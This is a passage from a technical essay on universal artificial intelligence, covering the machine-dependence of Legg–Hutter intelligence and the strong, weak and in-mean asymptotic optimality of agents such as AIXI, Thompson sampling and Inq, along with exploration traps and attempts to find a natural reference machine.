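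The measure in Corollary 14 is also hard to dismiss as exotic. With two actions, ν is among the simplest environments. If ε is 1/128, the original machine's programs need seven extra bits on the altered one, and a program that simulates the altered machine needs little more than a description of the original. Requiring short compilers in both directions would therefore not exclude this measure.

Leike and Hutter prove Corollary 15 with the dogmatic prior. AIXI has the highest score on its own measure, and under that prior it imitates the chosen policy for so long that the two scores differ by less than ε. The remixing lemma gives a shorter proof, which puts weight 1 − ε on an environment that gives reward 1 at every step while the agent follows the chosen policy and reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The policy then scores at least 1 − ε, and no policy scores more than 1. Leike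 and Hutter remark that "do nothing" can therefore be the most intelligent policy, up to ε.

AIXI's top score is therefore little evidence in its favour, because AIXI gets that score only when the measure uses AIXI's own mixture, and then by definition. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality uses no weights, so the choice of weights can't bias it. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy has at least as high a value in every environment and a higher value in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. If another policy were never worse than AIXI and sometimes better, its weighted average value would be higher than AIXI's, because all the weights are positive. But AIXI has the highest weighted average, so no such policy exists.

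Pareto optimality can exclude policies when the class of environments is small. Suppose the class contains only two slot machines, A and B. In A, the left arm pays with probability 0.3 and the right with 0.2. In B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. Always pulling the right arm is not Pareto optimal, because always pulling the left is better in both.

Adding a machine C, on which the right arm always pays and the left never does, still leaves the policy of always pulling right Pareto dominated. A rival that pulls the right arm until it first fails, and the left arm from then on, earns the same in C and more in A and B. The rival no longer dominates if the class also includes an environment D in which the first pull always fails and the second pull determines all rewards from the second step on, with right earning 1 per step and left earning 0. With a discount rate of 0.9, always pulling right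 has the value 0.9 in D, and the rival has the value 0.

Leike and Hutter call environments like D *buddy environments*. Their Theorem 18 says that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all the lower semicomputable environments, because such a class contains a buddy against each possible rival. The proof supposes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

1. Suppose a rival is at least as good as π in every environment and better in one. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both can reach, at a step k where later rewards still count. Before that step, the history contains only actions that both would take.
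2. Let the buddy environment produce the percepts of that history, one after another, whatever the agent does. At step k it checks the agent's action. If the action is the one π takes, it pays 1 from then on, and otherwise it pays 0 from then on.
3. Both policies go through the same history in this environment and collect the same rewards up to step k. After that, π gets everything and the rival gets nothing.
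4. The rival is therefore worse than π in the buddy environment, which contradicts step 1.

The buddy environment is computable even if π isn't, because a program for it only needs to store one finite history and one action. It also has only finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments too, as Leike and Hutter note.

The theorem matters because eliminating dominated options is the least controversial part of decision theory. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes choice under uncertainty in two steps. The decision maker first discards every weakly dominated option, a step almost all researchers accept. She then chooses among the remaining options, using one of several "reasonable" methods, none of them uniquely best. When the options are policies and the possible states are all computable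 environments, the first step discards nothing, not even a policy that never learns or one that gives up every reward it finds, so the choice depends entirely on the second step.

### Any two policies can swap places

Leike and Hutter use a buddy environment to show that no policy is dominated. Combined with their remixing lemma (Lemma 1), this environment also implies a result about rankings that they don't state. If two deterministic policies π and σ act differently after some history that both can reach, while later rewards still count, then some universal mixture gives π a higher score than σ, and another gives σ the higher score.

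1. Take the shortest history of this kind, and let k be the step at which the policies part. Let D be the share of the total discount weight that falls on step k and later steps. Since later rewards count, D is positive.
2. In π's buddy environment, the value of π exceeds that of σ by exactly D.
3. Give the buddy environment the weight 3/4 and an ordinary universal mixture ξ the weight 1/4. By the remixing lemma, the result is a universal mixture.
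4. The two policies behave identically before step k, so their values in ξ differ by at most D. The ordinary part can therefore reduce π's lead by at most D/4, while the buddy part contributes 3D/4. π leads by at least D/2.
5. Using σ's buddy environment instead puts σ ahead by at least D/2.

If the policies first differ at step 1, D is 1 and the lead is at least half of the scale. With a discount rate of 0.9, policies that first differ at step 11 have a D of about 0.35 and a lead of at least 0.17. If they first differ at step 45, the guaranteed lead is about 0.005, so the order still reverses but the scores barely differ.

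The conditions exclude only pairs of deterministic policies that never choose different actions at a history both can reach while rewards still count. Such policies earn the same reward in every environment, so no measure could rank one above the other. For every other pair, some universal mixtures rank one policy higher and others rank the other higher. The earlier mixtures that gave the predictor or the anti-predictor a weight of 0.9 reversed the order of one-boxing and two-boxing in this way. Buddy environments do the same for any such pair, without a predictor.

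This result doesn't mean that every ordering of several policies is possible. Suppose the lifetime is two steps and four policies take the same first action, after which the agent sees either 0 or 1. The first policy then always goes left, and the second always goes right. The third goes left on 0 and right on 1, and the fourth does the reverse. Alexander and colleagues prove that an agent that picks one of several policies at random at the start, and keeps to it, has a score equal to the weighted average of theirs. An agent that picks between the first two policies with a fair coin goes left half the time, whatever it sees, and so does an agent that picks between the last two. These two agents behave identically and so have the same score, which means the first two policies have the same average score as the last two. No reference machine can therefore rank both always-left and always-right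 above both of the others.

### Symmetric machines

Some researchers have tried to fix the score by restricting the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter suggest choosing a symmetric prior under which a random policy scores exactly one half, an idea they credit to a 2013 paper by Shane Legg and Joel Veness. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, develop this idea for rewards between −1 and 1, where negative rewards are punishments.

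The *dual* of an agent is the agent that acts as the original would if every reward were a punishment and every punishment a reward. The dual of an environment likewise swaps rewards and punishments. An agent's total reward in the dual of an environment is therefore the negative of the total reward that the agent's dual gets in the original environment.

Alexander and Hutter's machine adds one bit to the start of every program. If the bit is POS, the machine runs the program normally. If it is NEG, the machine runs the dual of the environment that the program describes. Each environment and its dual therefore have shortest programs of equal length, and so equal weight. Alexander and Hutter prove that an agent and its dual always have opposite scores on such a machine. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score is 0. The construction works for any universal machine if the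 encoding of histories meets a mild condition. They trace the idea of the extra bit to Legg and Veness.

Symmetry rules out measures that rank one reward-ignoring policy above another. This includes the version of Corollary 14 that sends every agent that starts by going left to hell, since the dual of that environment has the same weight and sends those agents to heaven. But a symmetric machine can still favour perverse agents that respond to rewards, as combining Alexander and Hutter's construction with Hibbard's shows.

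Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0.1 after the agent's first action, then −0.8 if the agent repeats the action and 0.8 if it switches. Its dual gives −0.1 first, then 0.8 for repeating and −0.8 for switching. Suppose also that Hibbard's machine has a one-bit program for the first environment. Adding the extra bit gives the environment and its dual two-bit programs, so each has a weight of 1/4. All other environments together can have arbitrarily little weight.

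| Agent | Total in the environment | Total in its dual | Score, up to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a reward, switches after a punishment | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Switches after a reward, repeats after a punishment | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Under this symmetric reference machine, the agent that learns the wrong lesson ranks above the agent that learns the right one. An environment that rewards repeating an action after a reward, together with its dual, reverses the order.

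Alexander and Hutter also defend the dependence on the machine as a possible advantage, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. On a machine that makes chess environments easiest to program, the score measures chess ability. This position is consistent, and Hibbard's proposition shows how far one can take it. But accepting it means giving up on a single ranking, since anyone who disputes which of two agents is more intelligent can choose a machine whose ranking supports their view.

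### The score in current use

The score still serves as a reference point for discussions of advanced AI. *From AGI to ASI*, whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, uses it to give some formal grounding to two informal notions. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. According to the paper, exact thresholds are unnecessary because the score is continuous, as long as ASI scores significantly higher than AGI.

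Taken literally, that claim would depend on the machine, because some universal mixture ranks the human-level system above the other. *From AGI to ASI* says that it does not use the score literally. It also acknowledges that the choice of machine, which theorists often treat as irrelevant in the limit, may matter in practice. Its definitions avoid this dependence mainly because they refer to tasks that people care about, and an agent's performance on those tasks doesn't depend on a reference machine. The report also mentions limiting the score to tasks of current and future human interest, either strictly or by giving them more probability. Many of AIXI's optimality guarantees would no longer hold under the strict version, and the looser one amounts to choosing a prior.

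The economists Dominitz and Manski welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to successful decisions in a wide range of environments, but reject their appeal to Occam's razor. They consider simplicity a vague notion that people interpret very differently, and they suspect that superintelligent machines might also disagree about it. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be true. They add that scientists find simple and complex things together everywhere, as when particles combine into galaxies and cells into mammals.

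Their charge of vagueness applies to the choice of reference machine, not to the formula. Once a machine is fixed, K(μ) is precise. But two people with different ideas of simplicity can each find a machine to match, so they would still disagree about which machine to use.

The objection about likelihood applies to only part of Legg and Hutter's case. They treat simple environments as more probable, but they also weight them more heavily so that agents score higher for using Occam's razor, as they do on intelligence tests. That second reason could hold even if the world were not especially simple. But the measure then rests on the assumption that using the razor is intelligent, so it can't provide evidence for that assumption.

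Hibbard also questions using Occam's razor to justify giving shorter programs more weight. He argues that the razor favours short programs as answers, whereas the score uses programs as questions, and longer programs pose harder questions that arguably deserve more weight. He notes in the published version of his paper that its reviewers discouraged this point. Legg and Hutter had already replied in part. They argued that a complex environment need not be difficult, since one that always gives the maximum reward is easy, and that an agent trying to work out which environment it is in needs the razor to choose among descriptions of the environment, not among solutions to it. Weights also cannot keep increasing with program length, because infinitely many environments have to share a finite total. Hibbard accepts this limit for infinite classes, but in his own finite model he allows environments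 with more states to have more weight.

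## Asymptotic optimality and its costs

Legg–Hutter intelligence depends on a prior, and every policy is Pareto optimal. Asymptotic optimality is meant to avoid both problems. It requires an agent to eventually do well in every environment of a class, however improbable the agent's prior makes it. AIXI does not meet this requirement, and the agents known to meet it explore more than AIXI does, which includes trying actions they expect to be disastrous.

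### Strong, in-mean and weak optimality

The requirement compares an agent with the best policy for the true environment, starting from wherever the agent now is. The *shortfall* of a policy π after a history h is

V*(h) − V(π, h)

where V(π, h) is the value of π from that point on in the true environment, and V*(h) is the highest value that any policy could have from there. Both values are shares of the remaining discount weight, so the shortfall doesn't shrink merely because later rewards count for less.

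Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak version of the requirement. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, also use a version based on the mean. In every environment of the class:

- *Strong* optimality requires that, with probability 1, the shortfall approaches zero.
- Optimality *in mean* requires that the expected shortfall at step t approaches zero as t grows.
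- *Weak* optimality requires that, with probability 1, the average of the shortfalls over the first t steps approaches zero.

A slot machine whose right arm always pays 1 and whose left arm always pays 0 separates the three. Each of these policies pulls the right arm except when it slips:

| Policy | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single slips: pulls left with probability 1/t at step t | Yes | Yes | Yes |
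| Double slips: the same, but every slip lasts two steps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduled slips: pulls left at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | No | No | Yes |
| Long slips: at step 2ⁿ, with probability 1/n, pulls left until step 2ⁿ⁺¹ | No | Yes | No |

With single slips, the shortfall at step t is at most 1/t, because a policy's value averages over its future coin tosses. The agent still slips infinitely often, with probability 1, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges. With double slips, the agent always makes a second wrong pull right after the first, so its shortfall between the two is at least 0.1 if the discount rate is 0.9. Such moments recur infinitely often, but the probability of one at any given step approaches zero as t grows.

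In an example from Leike and colleagues, an agent slips on a schedule, with a shortfall of at least 0.1 at every power-of-two time step. Only 11 of the first 1,024 steps are powers of two, and the average shortfall over the whole period is below 0.01. If the slips are long instead, they also become rarer, but each one covers half of the agent's life so far, so the average shortfall keeps returning to about one half.

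### Why AIXI fails

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. Leike and Hutter also cite his 2013 paper on AIXI's failure. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly optimal in this class, and the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

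Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example of an agent that stops exploring. One action always gives reward 0.5. The other gives reward 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving reward 1 and spreads the other half over the possible starting steps, with 1/4 on step 0, 1/12 on step 1, 1/24 on step 2 and so on.

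At step 0, trying the uncertain action has an expected value of 0.5875, so the agent should explore. Suppose that it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action never pays is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent returns to the safe action, which gives it no new information, and never tries the uncertain action again. If the uncertain action starts paying later, the agent falls short by 0.5 at every step from then on. Unlike the dogmatic prior, this prior contains no threat of hell. The agent stops because it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain.

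### Deterministic policies and a correction

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, if the discount function is computable. With a discount rate of 0.9, the proof runs as follows:

1. Take an environment in which "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0. Whenever a policy is about to play down three times in a row, its value is at most 0.365, against the 0.5 it could have. A strongly optimal policy must therefore stop doing this after some step T.
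2. Build another environment that is the same until step T. After T, the third down in a row pays 1, and so does every later down.
3. The policy never plays three downs in a row after T, so it receives the same rewards in both environments and acts the same in both. Its value in the second environment never rises above 0.5 after T, while a policy that always plays down has a value of at least 0.81.

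The proof relies on the policy being deterministic, which makes T a fixed number that the second environment's definition can include. An agent that randomizes can avoid this problem. Suppose it plays down at each step t independently with probability 1/∛t. At step 1,000 this probability is 0.1, and the probability of three downs in a row is about 0.001. The agent plays three downs in a row infinitely often, yet its expected loss from exploring approaches zero.

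Leike and Hutter (2015) were too sweeping when they cited this theorem to list strong asymptotic optimality as "impossible" and called weak optimality the only possible nontrivial notion. Leike states the theorem in his 2016 thesis for deterministic policies only, and Leike and colleagues described the case of random policies as open in the same year. Cohen, Catt and Hutter settled it in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) by constructing a random policy that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those with random elements. They assume a *bounded horizon*, meaning that the agent does not become ever more far-sighted. Geometric discounting meets this condition.

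Lattimore and Hutter show that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. For any such policy, they construct an environment that runs the policy's own program to find its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the opposite. The policy receives no reward, although it could have received 1 at every step. Cohen and colleagues say that a simple modification extends the result to computable random policies. Lattimore and Hutter qualify their result by saying that such an environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and that the world does not generally seem to be adversarial.

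The discount function imposes the other restriction. If step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), an agent's effective horizon grows in proportion to its age. The agent may then have to explore to find a hidden reward for as many steps as it has already taken, and exploration on that scale never becomes a negligible share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal under this discounting.

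### Agents that explore enough

Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts on the first one that fits its history. At each step n, it has a 1/n probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps. The bursts eventually become long enough to uncover any reward that takes a fixed number of steps to reach, but the fraction of time the agent spends on them shrinks to zero. With geometric discounting, the agent is weakly optimal in deterministic environments.

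Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes optimistic agents, which act on the most favourable hypothesis they haven't yet ruled out. These agents eventually act optimally when the class of environments is finite or compact, but the class of all computable environments is neither.

*BayesExp*, which Tor Lattimore defined in his 2013 thesis, adds exploration to a Bayesian agent. It measures learning by *information gain*, the distance between its beliefs before and after an observation. An agent that starts with two equally likely environments and ends with odds of nine to one has gained about 0.53 bits, out of the one bit it would gain by becoming certain. When the expected gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, BayesExp explores for a whole effective horizon, choosing the actions expected to yield the most information. If the prior has finite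 entropy, these phases become rarer. BayesExp is weakly optimal for every reference machine, provided its horizon grows more slowly than time. A dogmatic prior can therefore delay BayesExp but cannot keep it on one arm forever.

In *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. With probability 1, the true environment's weight does not fall to zero, so the agent keeps acting on it from time to time. The agent also eventually draws a false environment that predicts higher reward from another policy, and it tests the prediction by following that policy. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment, however fast the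 horizon grows.

Leike and colleagues also showed that Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In their example, the agent can earn 0.5 per step, or take two unrewarded steps to check whether a better reward has become available. Once it has taken the first step, it always takes the second, even when there is nothing to find and returning would be better. With a discount rate of 0.9, its value at that moment is then at most 0.405, against 0.45 for returning, and this happens infinitely often. They left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Both papers by Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe it as weakly optimal and credit Leike and colleagues' 2016 paper, which doesn't claim this.

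The strongly optimal agent of 2019 is *Inq*, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. It usually takes the Bayes-optimal action, but at each step it may instead follow an "expedition", a plan of m steps with the highest expected information gain. The probability of following a given expedition is proportional to that expected gain, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)). Inq decides separately at each step whether to continue, which lets it avoid Thompson sampling's double slips. For a three-step expedition, each step has a probability of at most 1/36, so the probability of completing all three is at most 1 in 46,656. The total information to be gained is finite, so the probability of exploring approaches zero, and by then Inq can accurately predict the results of any plan of a given length. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal.

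*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes *AIQI* (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which, unlike the agents above, does not reason about possible environments. It records how much reward followed its earlier actions and predicts its future reward from the history, much as Solomonoff prediction predicts the next bit. At each step it picks a random action with constant probability τ, and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

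Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, AIQI's shortfall eventually stays at or below a chosen tolerance ε. For a discount rate of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, their theorem requires τ to be at most 0.001 and AIQI to count rewards over at least 66 steps. With fixed settings, AIQI can't get arbitrarily close to the optimum because it never stops making random moves.

The proof assumes a *grain of truth*, meaning that AIQI's prior gives some weight to the right hypothesis, so the guarantee still depends on the prior. Because AIQI's future rewards depend on its later actions, which depend on its later predictions, its hypotheses must include the true distribution of rewards for an agent that predicts using those same hypotheses. Kim and Lee point out that *reflective oracles* can meet this condition. These are idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that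 consult the same device. The guarantee also covers only histories that AIQI itself produced. If another policy produced the history, AIQI may learn how much an action earns when that policy chooses the later actions, which can differ from what AIQI could earn.

### Traps

The shortfall compares an agent only with what is still possible. Recall the agent that can leave a door closed for a reward of 0.1 at every step, or open it and receive either 1 or 0 at every later step. Asymptotic optimality judges the two obvious policies as follows:

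| | Opening is good | Opening is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door at once | Optimal, earns 1 | Optimal, earns 0 |
| Never opens the door | Not optimal, earns 0.1 | Optimal, earns 0.1 |

After opening the bad door, the agent gets 0 whatever it does, so its shortfall is zero. Opening the door at once is therefore strongly optimal over these two environments, while never opening it is not. This holds even if opening the door is a million times more likely to be bad than good.

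Lattimore and Hutter noticed that their definitions count an agent in hell as optimal, and they thought this was unavoidable when an agent learns in an environment where some mistakes are permanent. Cohen and colleagues point out that even an agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives no reward afterwards is strongly optimal.

The agents that pass the test fall into traps. In the dogmatic slot machine example, the punishing environment had a share of 0.8 and the ordinary mixture 0.2. If we treat the ordinary mixture as a single environment that Thompson sampling can draw, the agent draws it one time in five on average and then tries the right arm. This frees the agent from the dogma if the threat is false, but if the threat is true, the agent ends up in hell with probability 1. Leike and Hutter similarly criticize BayesExp for having to take exploratory actions it knows are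 very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* proves this for every strongly optimal agent. The theorem assumes that the agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, that the true environment is one of them, and that the true environment contains "no heaven", meaning that the agent's value doesn't approach 1. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring from which a computable plan of fixed length brings the event about with at least some fixed positive probability.

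The proof shows that the agent tries everything:

1. Suppose the agent carries out a certain one-step plan only nine times in all, although the situation for it keeps recurring.
2. Consider an environment that behaves like the true one until the plan's tenth use and then pays 1 for ever. It is computable, so the agent has to be optimal there too.
3. The agent never makes the tenth attempt, so it cannot tell the two environments apart and acts the same in both. In the second one, a value of 1 is within reach each time the situation recurs, while the agent's own value stays below 1 by a margin. Its shortfall doesn't approach zero, which contradicts step 2.
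4. The agent therefore carries out the plan infinitely often, and an induction extends this to longer plans. If a plan destroys the agent with probability 0.01 each time, the agent survives 1,000 attempts with a probability of about 0.00004.

Cohen and colleagues take the event to be the agent's destruction, and call the agent "incapacitated" if destruction becomes inaccessible. They compare this with a mental hospital that keeps pens away from its patients. The term is too strong for some cases. Destruction also becomes inaccessible if someone fences off a cliff, and Cohen and colleagues concede that the term doesn't suit a chess program. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long destruction takes.

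The same happens to a weakly optimal agent when the dangerous situation recurs at a fixed share of all steps. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even if the true environment contains a heaven. The theorem doesn't cover AIQI, which is only optimal up to a tolerance, but AIQI's random moves are still dangerous. With two actions and τ = 0.001, it takes the action it thinks worse about once in 2,000 steps, so if that action is always fatal, it survives about 2,000 steps on average.

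One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't test it, though he would have gained a great deal if it were true. Given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

One response is to assume that no mistake is permanent. Leike and colleagues call an environment *recoverable* if an agent that has behaved badly up to step t can switch to the best policy and its loss from the earlier behavior approaches zero as t grows. In such environments, and with a suitable discount function, Thompson sampling's average reward per step approaches that of the best policy. Recoverability is a very strong assumption under geometric discounting, because an agent with a fixed horizon must be able to recover faster and faster.

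Cohen and colleagues propose a weaker goal instead. Their agent *Mentee* lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the action whenever it explores. With a bounded horizon, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero. Like the guarantee for meta-induction, this one is relative, since Mentee may never find a reward that its mentor would not look for. Mentee's safety also depends on how safely the mentor acts.

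### Any finite stretch of behaviour

Asymptotic optimality does not constrain what an agent does in its first million steps. An agent can follow any rule for those steps, then erase its memory and run Inq as if the next step were the first. What remains of a computable environment after a finite history is itself a computable environment, so Inq's shortfall in it approaches zero with probability 1. Under geometric discounting, this agent is therefore strongly optimal.

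The prior also affects how long an agent takes to behave well. With a dogmatic prior that gives the ordinary mixture a share of one in a thousand, Thompson sampling needs about a thousand draws to pull the right arm. With a share of 2^(−100), it needs about 10³⁰ draws, although both agents are asymptotically optimal in mean.

Even without such a prior, an asymptotically optimal agent can do worse than a Bayesian one for a long time. Leike and colleagues describe a slot machine with one arm that always pays 0.99 and 100 others, of which one pays 1 and the rest pay 0. Each of the 100 is equally likely to be the best arm. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling the 0.99 arm and loses one unit of reward over 100 steps. Thompson sampling tries the other arms one by one and loses about 50 units.

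The guarantees are also a poor guide to performance. Cohen and colleagues tested approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simulated grids where the agent must find a cell that dispenses rewards. All three did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid. Thompson sampling fell behind on a 20 × 20 grid, but Inq and BayesExp still performed similarly, even though only Inq is strongly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter remark that in practice "we usually care about more immediate behaviour".

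The criterion does not rank the options in a choice that an agent faces only once. Suppose two agents meet the same being at step 1, either Newcomb's predictor or the anti-predictor, and never meet either again. One agent takes one box, the other takes two, and both run Inq from step 2. Both are strongly optimal whichever being they met, although one gets about a million dollars less than the other.

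## The search for a natural reference machine

Asymptotic optimality doesn't determine what an agent should do in a situation that arises only once, so that choice still depends on the prior and, for priors built from program lengths, on the reference machine. This would matter less if there were a good reason to prefer one machine's measure of simplicity over the others'. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, called identifying "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. He thought a proper solution would remove one of the two main criticisms of algorithmic information theory, the field that measures complexity by program length.

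The goal in the modest version of Hutter's question is to identify properties that a good reference machine should have and prove that at least one machine has them all. In the ambitious version, it is to find a single best machine. Two years later, *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) still listed the question as open.

### Closeness to a standard machine

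Strange universal machines are easy to build. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million coin tosses. His altered machine prints s if its program is 0. If the program starts with 1, it runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The altered machine is still universal, because it can run any program for the ordinary machine with a 1 added in front. But given a random program, it prints s with probability greater than 1/2, compared with about 2^(−1,000,000) for the ordinary machine.

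The altered machine needs a compiler of only one bit to run the ordinary machine's programs, but the ordinary machine needs one of about a million bits to run the altered machine's programs, because that compiler has to contain s. The long compiler seems to be what is wrong with the altered machine, so a natural requirement is that a reference machine have short compilers to and from some standard machine. If neither compiler is longer than ten bits, the two machines' probabilities for any string differ by a factor of at most 1,024. Nobody could then give a complicated environment a large weight by assigning it a very short program.

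As the compiler sizes for the bad priors showed, this requirement would exclude elaborate dogmas but not simple ones, such as always pulling the left arm. Leike and Hutter point out the more basic difficulty that the requirement only moves the choice to the standard machine. Compiler lengths in both directions measure how far apart two machines are, but they don't show which one is strange. If someone made Müller's altered machine the standard, the ordinary machine would fail the test by the same million bits.

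### Machines that simulate one another

Müller's idea was to use the difference between the two directions. If unnatural machines are hard to simulate, then machines that simulate one another at random should rarely end up simulating an unnatural one. His procedure needs no standard machine:

1. Feed a universal machine one random bit. From then on, it behaves like some machine, possibly a different one. After a 1, for example, the altered machine behaves like the ordinary one.
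2. Keep feeding it random bits, but skip any bit after which it would no longer be universal. At least one of the two possible bits always leaves a universal machine.
3. Work out what share of the time this random walk spends at each machine in the long run, and use that share as the machine's weight.

From the altered machine, the walk moves to the ordinary one at the next step, because a 0 would leave a machine that can only print s. Returning takes about a million specific bits, so the walk should spend only a tiny share of its time at the altered machine. Averaging a string's probability over all machines, weighted by their shares, would then give a probability that doesn't depend on any one machine. Hutter called an earlier version of this idea "a remarkable approach".

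The method requires the shares to settle into a *stationary distribution*, a set of weights that sums to 1 and stays the same as the walk continues. Müller proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. His proof constructs a chain of machines that the walk might never leave. The nth machine in the chain reads n bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain. Every machine in the chain is universal, because enough zeros always lead to the ordinary machine.

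| Place in the chain | Bits read | Probability of leaving here | Probability of still being in the chain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/16 | 0.308 |

The last column falls towards about 0.289, so a walk that starts at the first machine has at least this probability of never returning to it. Since every universal machine can simulate every other, a walk from any machine may likewise never return, and the long-run share of every machine is zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine in it mostly simulates slightly modified copies of itself.

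Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set restarts as one chosen home machine whenever a certain string of bits, the reset string, appears in its input. If the reset string has two bits, the home machine's stationary probability is at least one quarter. But someone has to choose the home machine and the reset string, and different choices give different probabilities.

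### Renaming the outputs

Müller also proved that no restricted set can be the only natural one. Applying a fixed rule to the output of every machine in a set, such as swapping 0s and 1s, doesn't affect which machine simulates which. If the original set has a stationary distribution, the new set therefore has one with the same shares. The probabilities move to different strings, so if 10111 had probability 0.01 in the old set, 01000 has it in the new one. Some rule always produces a different set, and there is as much reason to call that set natural as the original.

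Müller interprets the change of outputs as a renaming of what the strings describe. Suppose a physicist wants to measure the complexity of the state of a gas in a box. She can list the particles' positions before their velocities or after them, and she can write the numbers in many formats. Each choice gives a different string, possibly with a different complexity, and nothing about the gas determines which choice is right. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, and he regards this as his main result. However, his theorems prove it only for his own construction, and the wider claim rests on the argument about renaming.

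Allowing only simple renamings already requires a reference machine to judge which ones are simple. For example, a rule that swaps s with a string of a million zeros seems complicated because it has to mention all of s, but that judgment depends on the machine. Hutter's list of open problems includes an older version of this difficulty, Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "emeralds found until 2020 are green, and later ones are blue". Now let "grue" mean green until 2020 and blue afterwards, and let "bleen" mean the reverse. In a language with these words, the second hypothesis becomes "all emeralds are grue", and the first now needs a date.

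### Averaging over all machines

Young avoids choosing a machine by using all of them. His *hierarchical Solomonoff induction* gives every universal machine a weight and predicts with the weighted average of their probabilities. He calls these weights a *hyperprior* because they form a prior over priors.

This yields exactly the same class of priors as before. An average of universal mixtures is again a universal mixture, because it gives every member of the class a positive weight. The converse takes more work. Let ξ be any universal mixture, and let c be any average over all the machines. Since c belongs to the class that ξ averages over, it has some positive weight in ξ. Take away a part δ of that weight and scale up what remains. The result is another universal mixture ξ′, and

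ξ = (1 − δ)ξ′ + δc

Some universal machine has ξ′ as its prior, so the right-hand side averages over all machines, with most of the weight on that one. Every universal mixture is therefore also a hierarchical mixture. By the same algebra, a dogmatic prior is an average over all machines, with almost all the weight on a dogmatic machine. Averaging reduces a machine's bias only if the hyperprior gives that machine little weight.

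Unlike a single machine, a hyperprior can learn from a collection of separate sequences. After each sequence, Young multiplies every machine's weight by the probability it assigned to that sequence. If machine A assigns every sequence twice the probability that machine B does, ten sequences multiply the odds in favour of A by 1,024. The order of the sequences doesn't affect the result, whereas a single machine would have to read them as one long string, and its predictions might reflect patterns in the order that have nothing to do with the sequences' source.

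Young also proves a bound on the total error. If the hyperprior gives the true source of the sequences a weight of 2^(−100), the method's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the true source by less than 100 bits, however many sequences there are. The average excess is therefore less than 0.1 bits per sequence for 1,000 sequences, and less than 0.0001 bits for a million. But Young acknowledges that the bound depends on the hyperprior in the same way that the ordinary bound depends on the machine.

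The theorem concerns prediction. For an agent, updating helps only if the data include the results of actions for which the machines make different predictions. Records of other players pulling the right arm and winning would refute a dogmatic machine that predicts endless zeros for that arm, but the agent's own record of pulling the left arm would leave that machine's odds unchanged.

Young describes his theorem as a partial answer to Hutter's question. If a class of natural machines has properties that are especially good for induction, it must restrict the weights, because freely choosing positive weights for all the machines can produce every universal prior, good or bad. This rules out one way of defining the class. The theorem doesn't establish which properties a natural machine should have or whether any machine has them all, which the modest version of the question requires, and it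 doesn't identify a best machine.

### A language model as the reference machine

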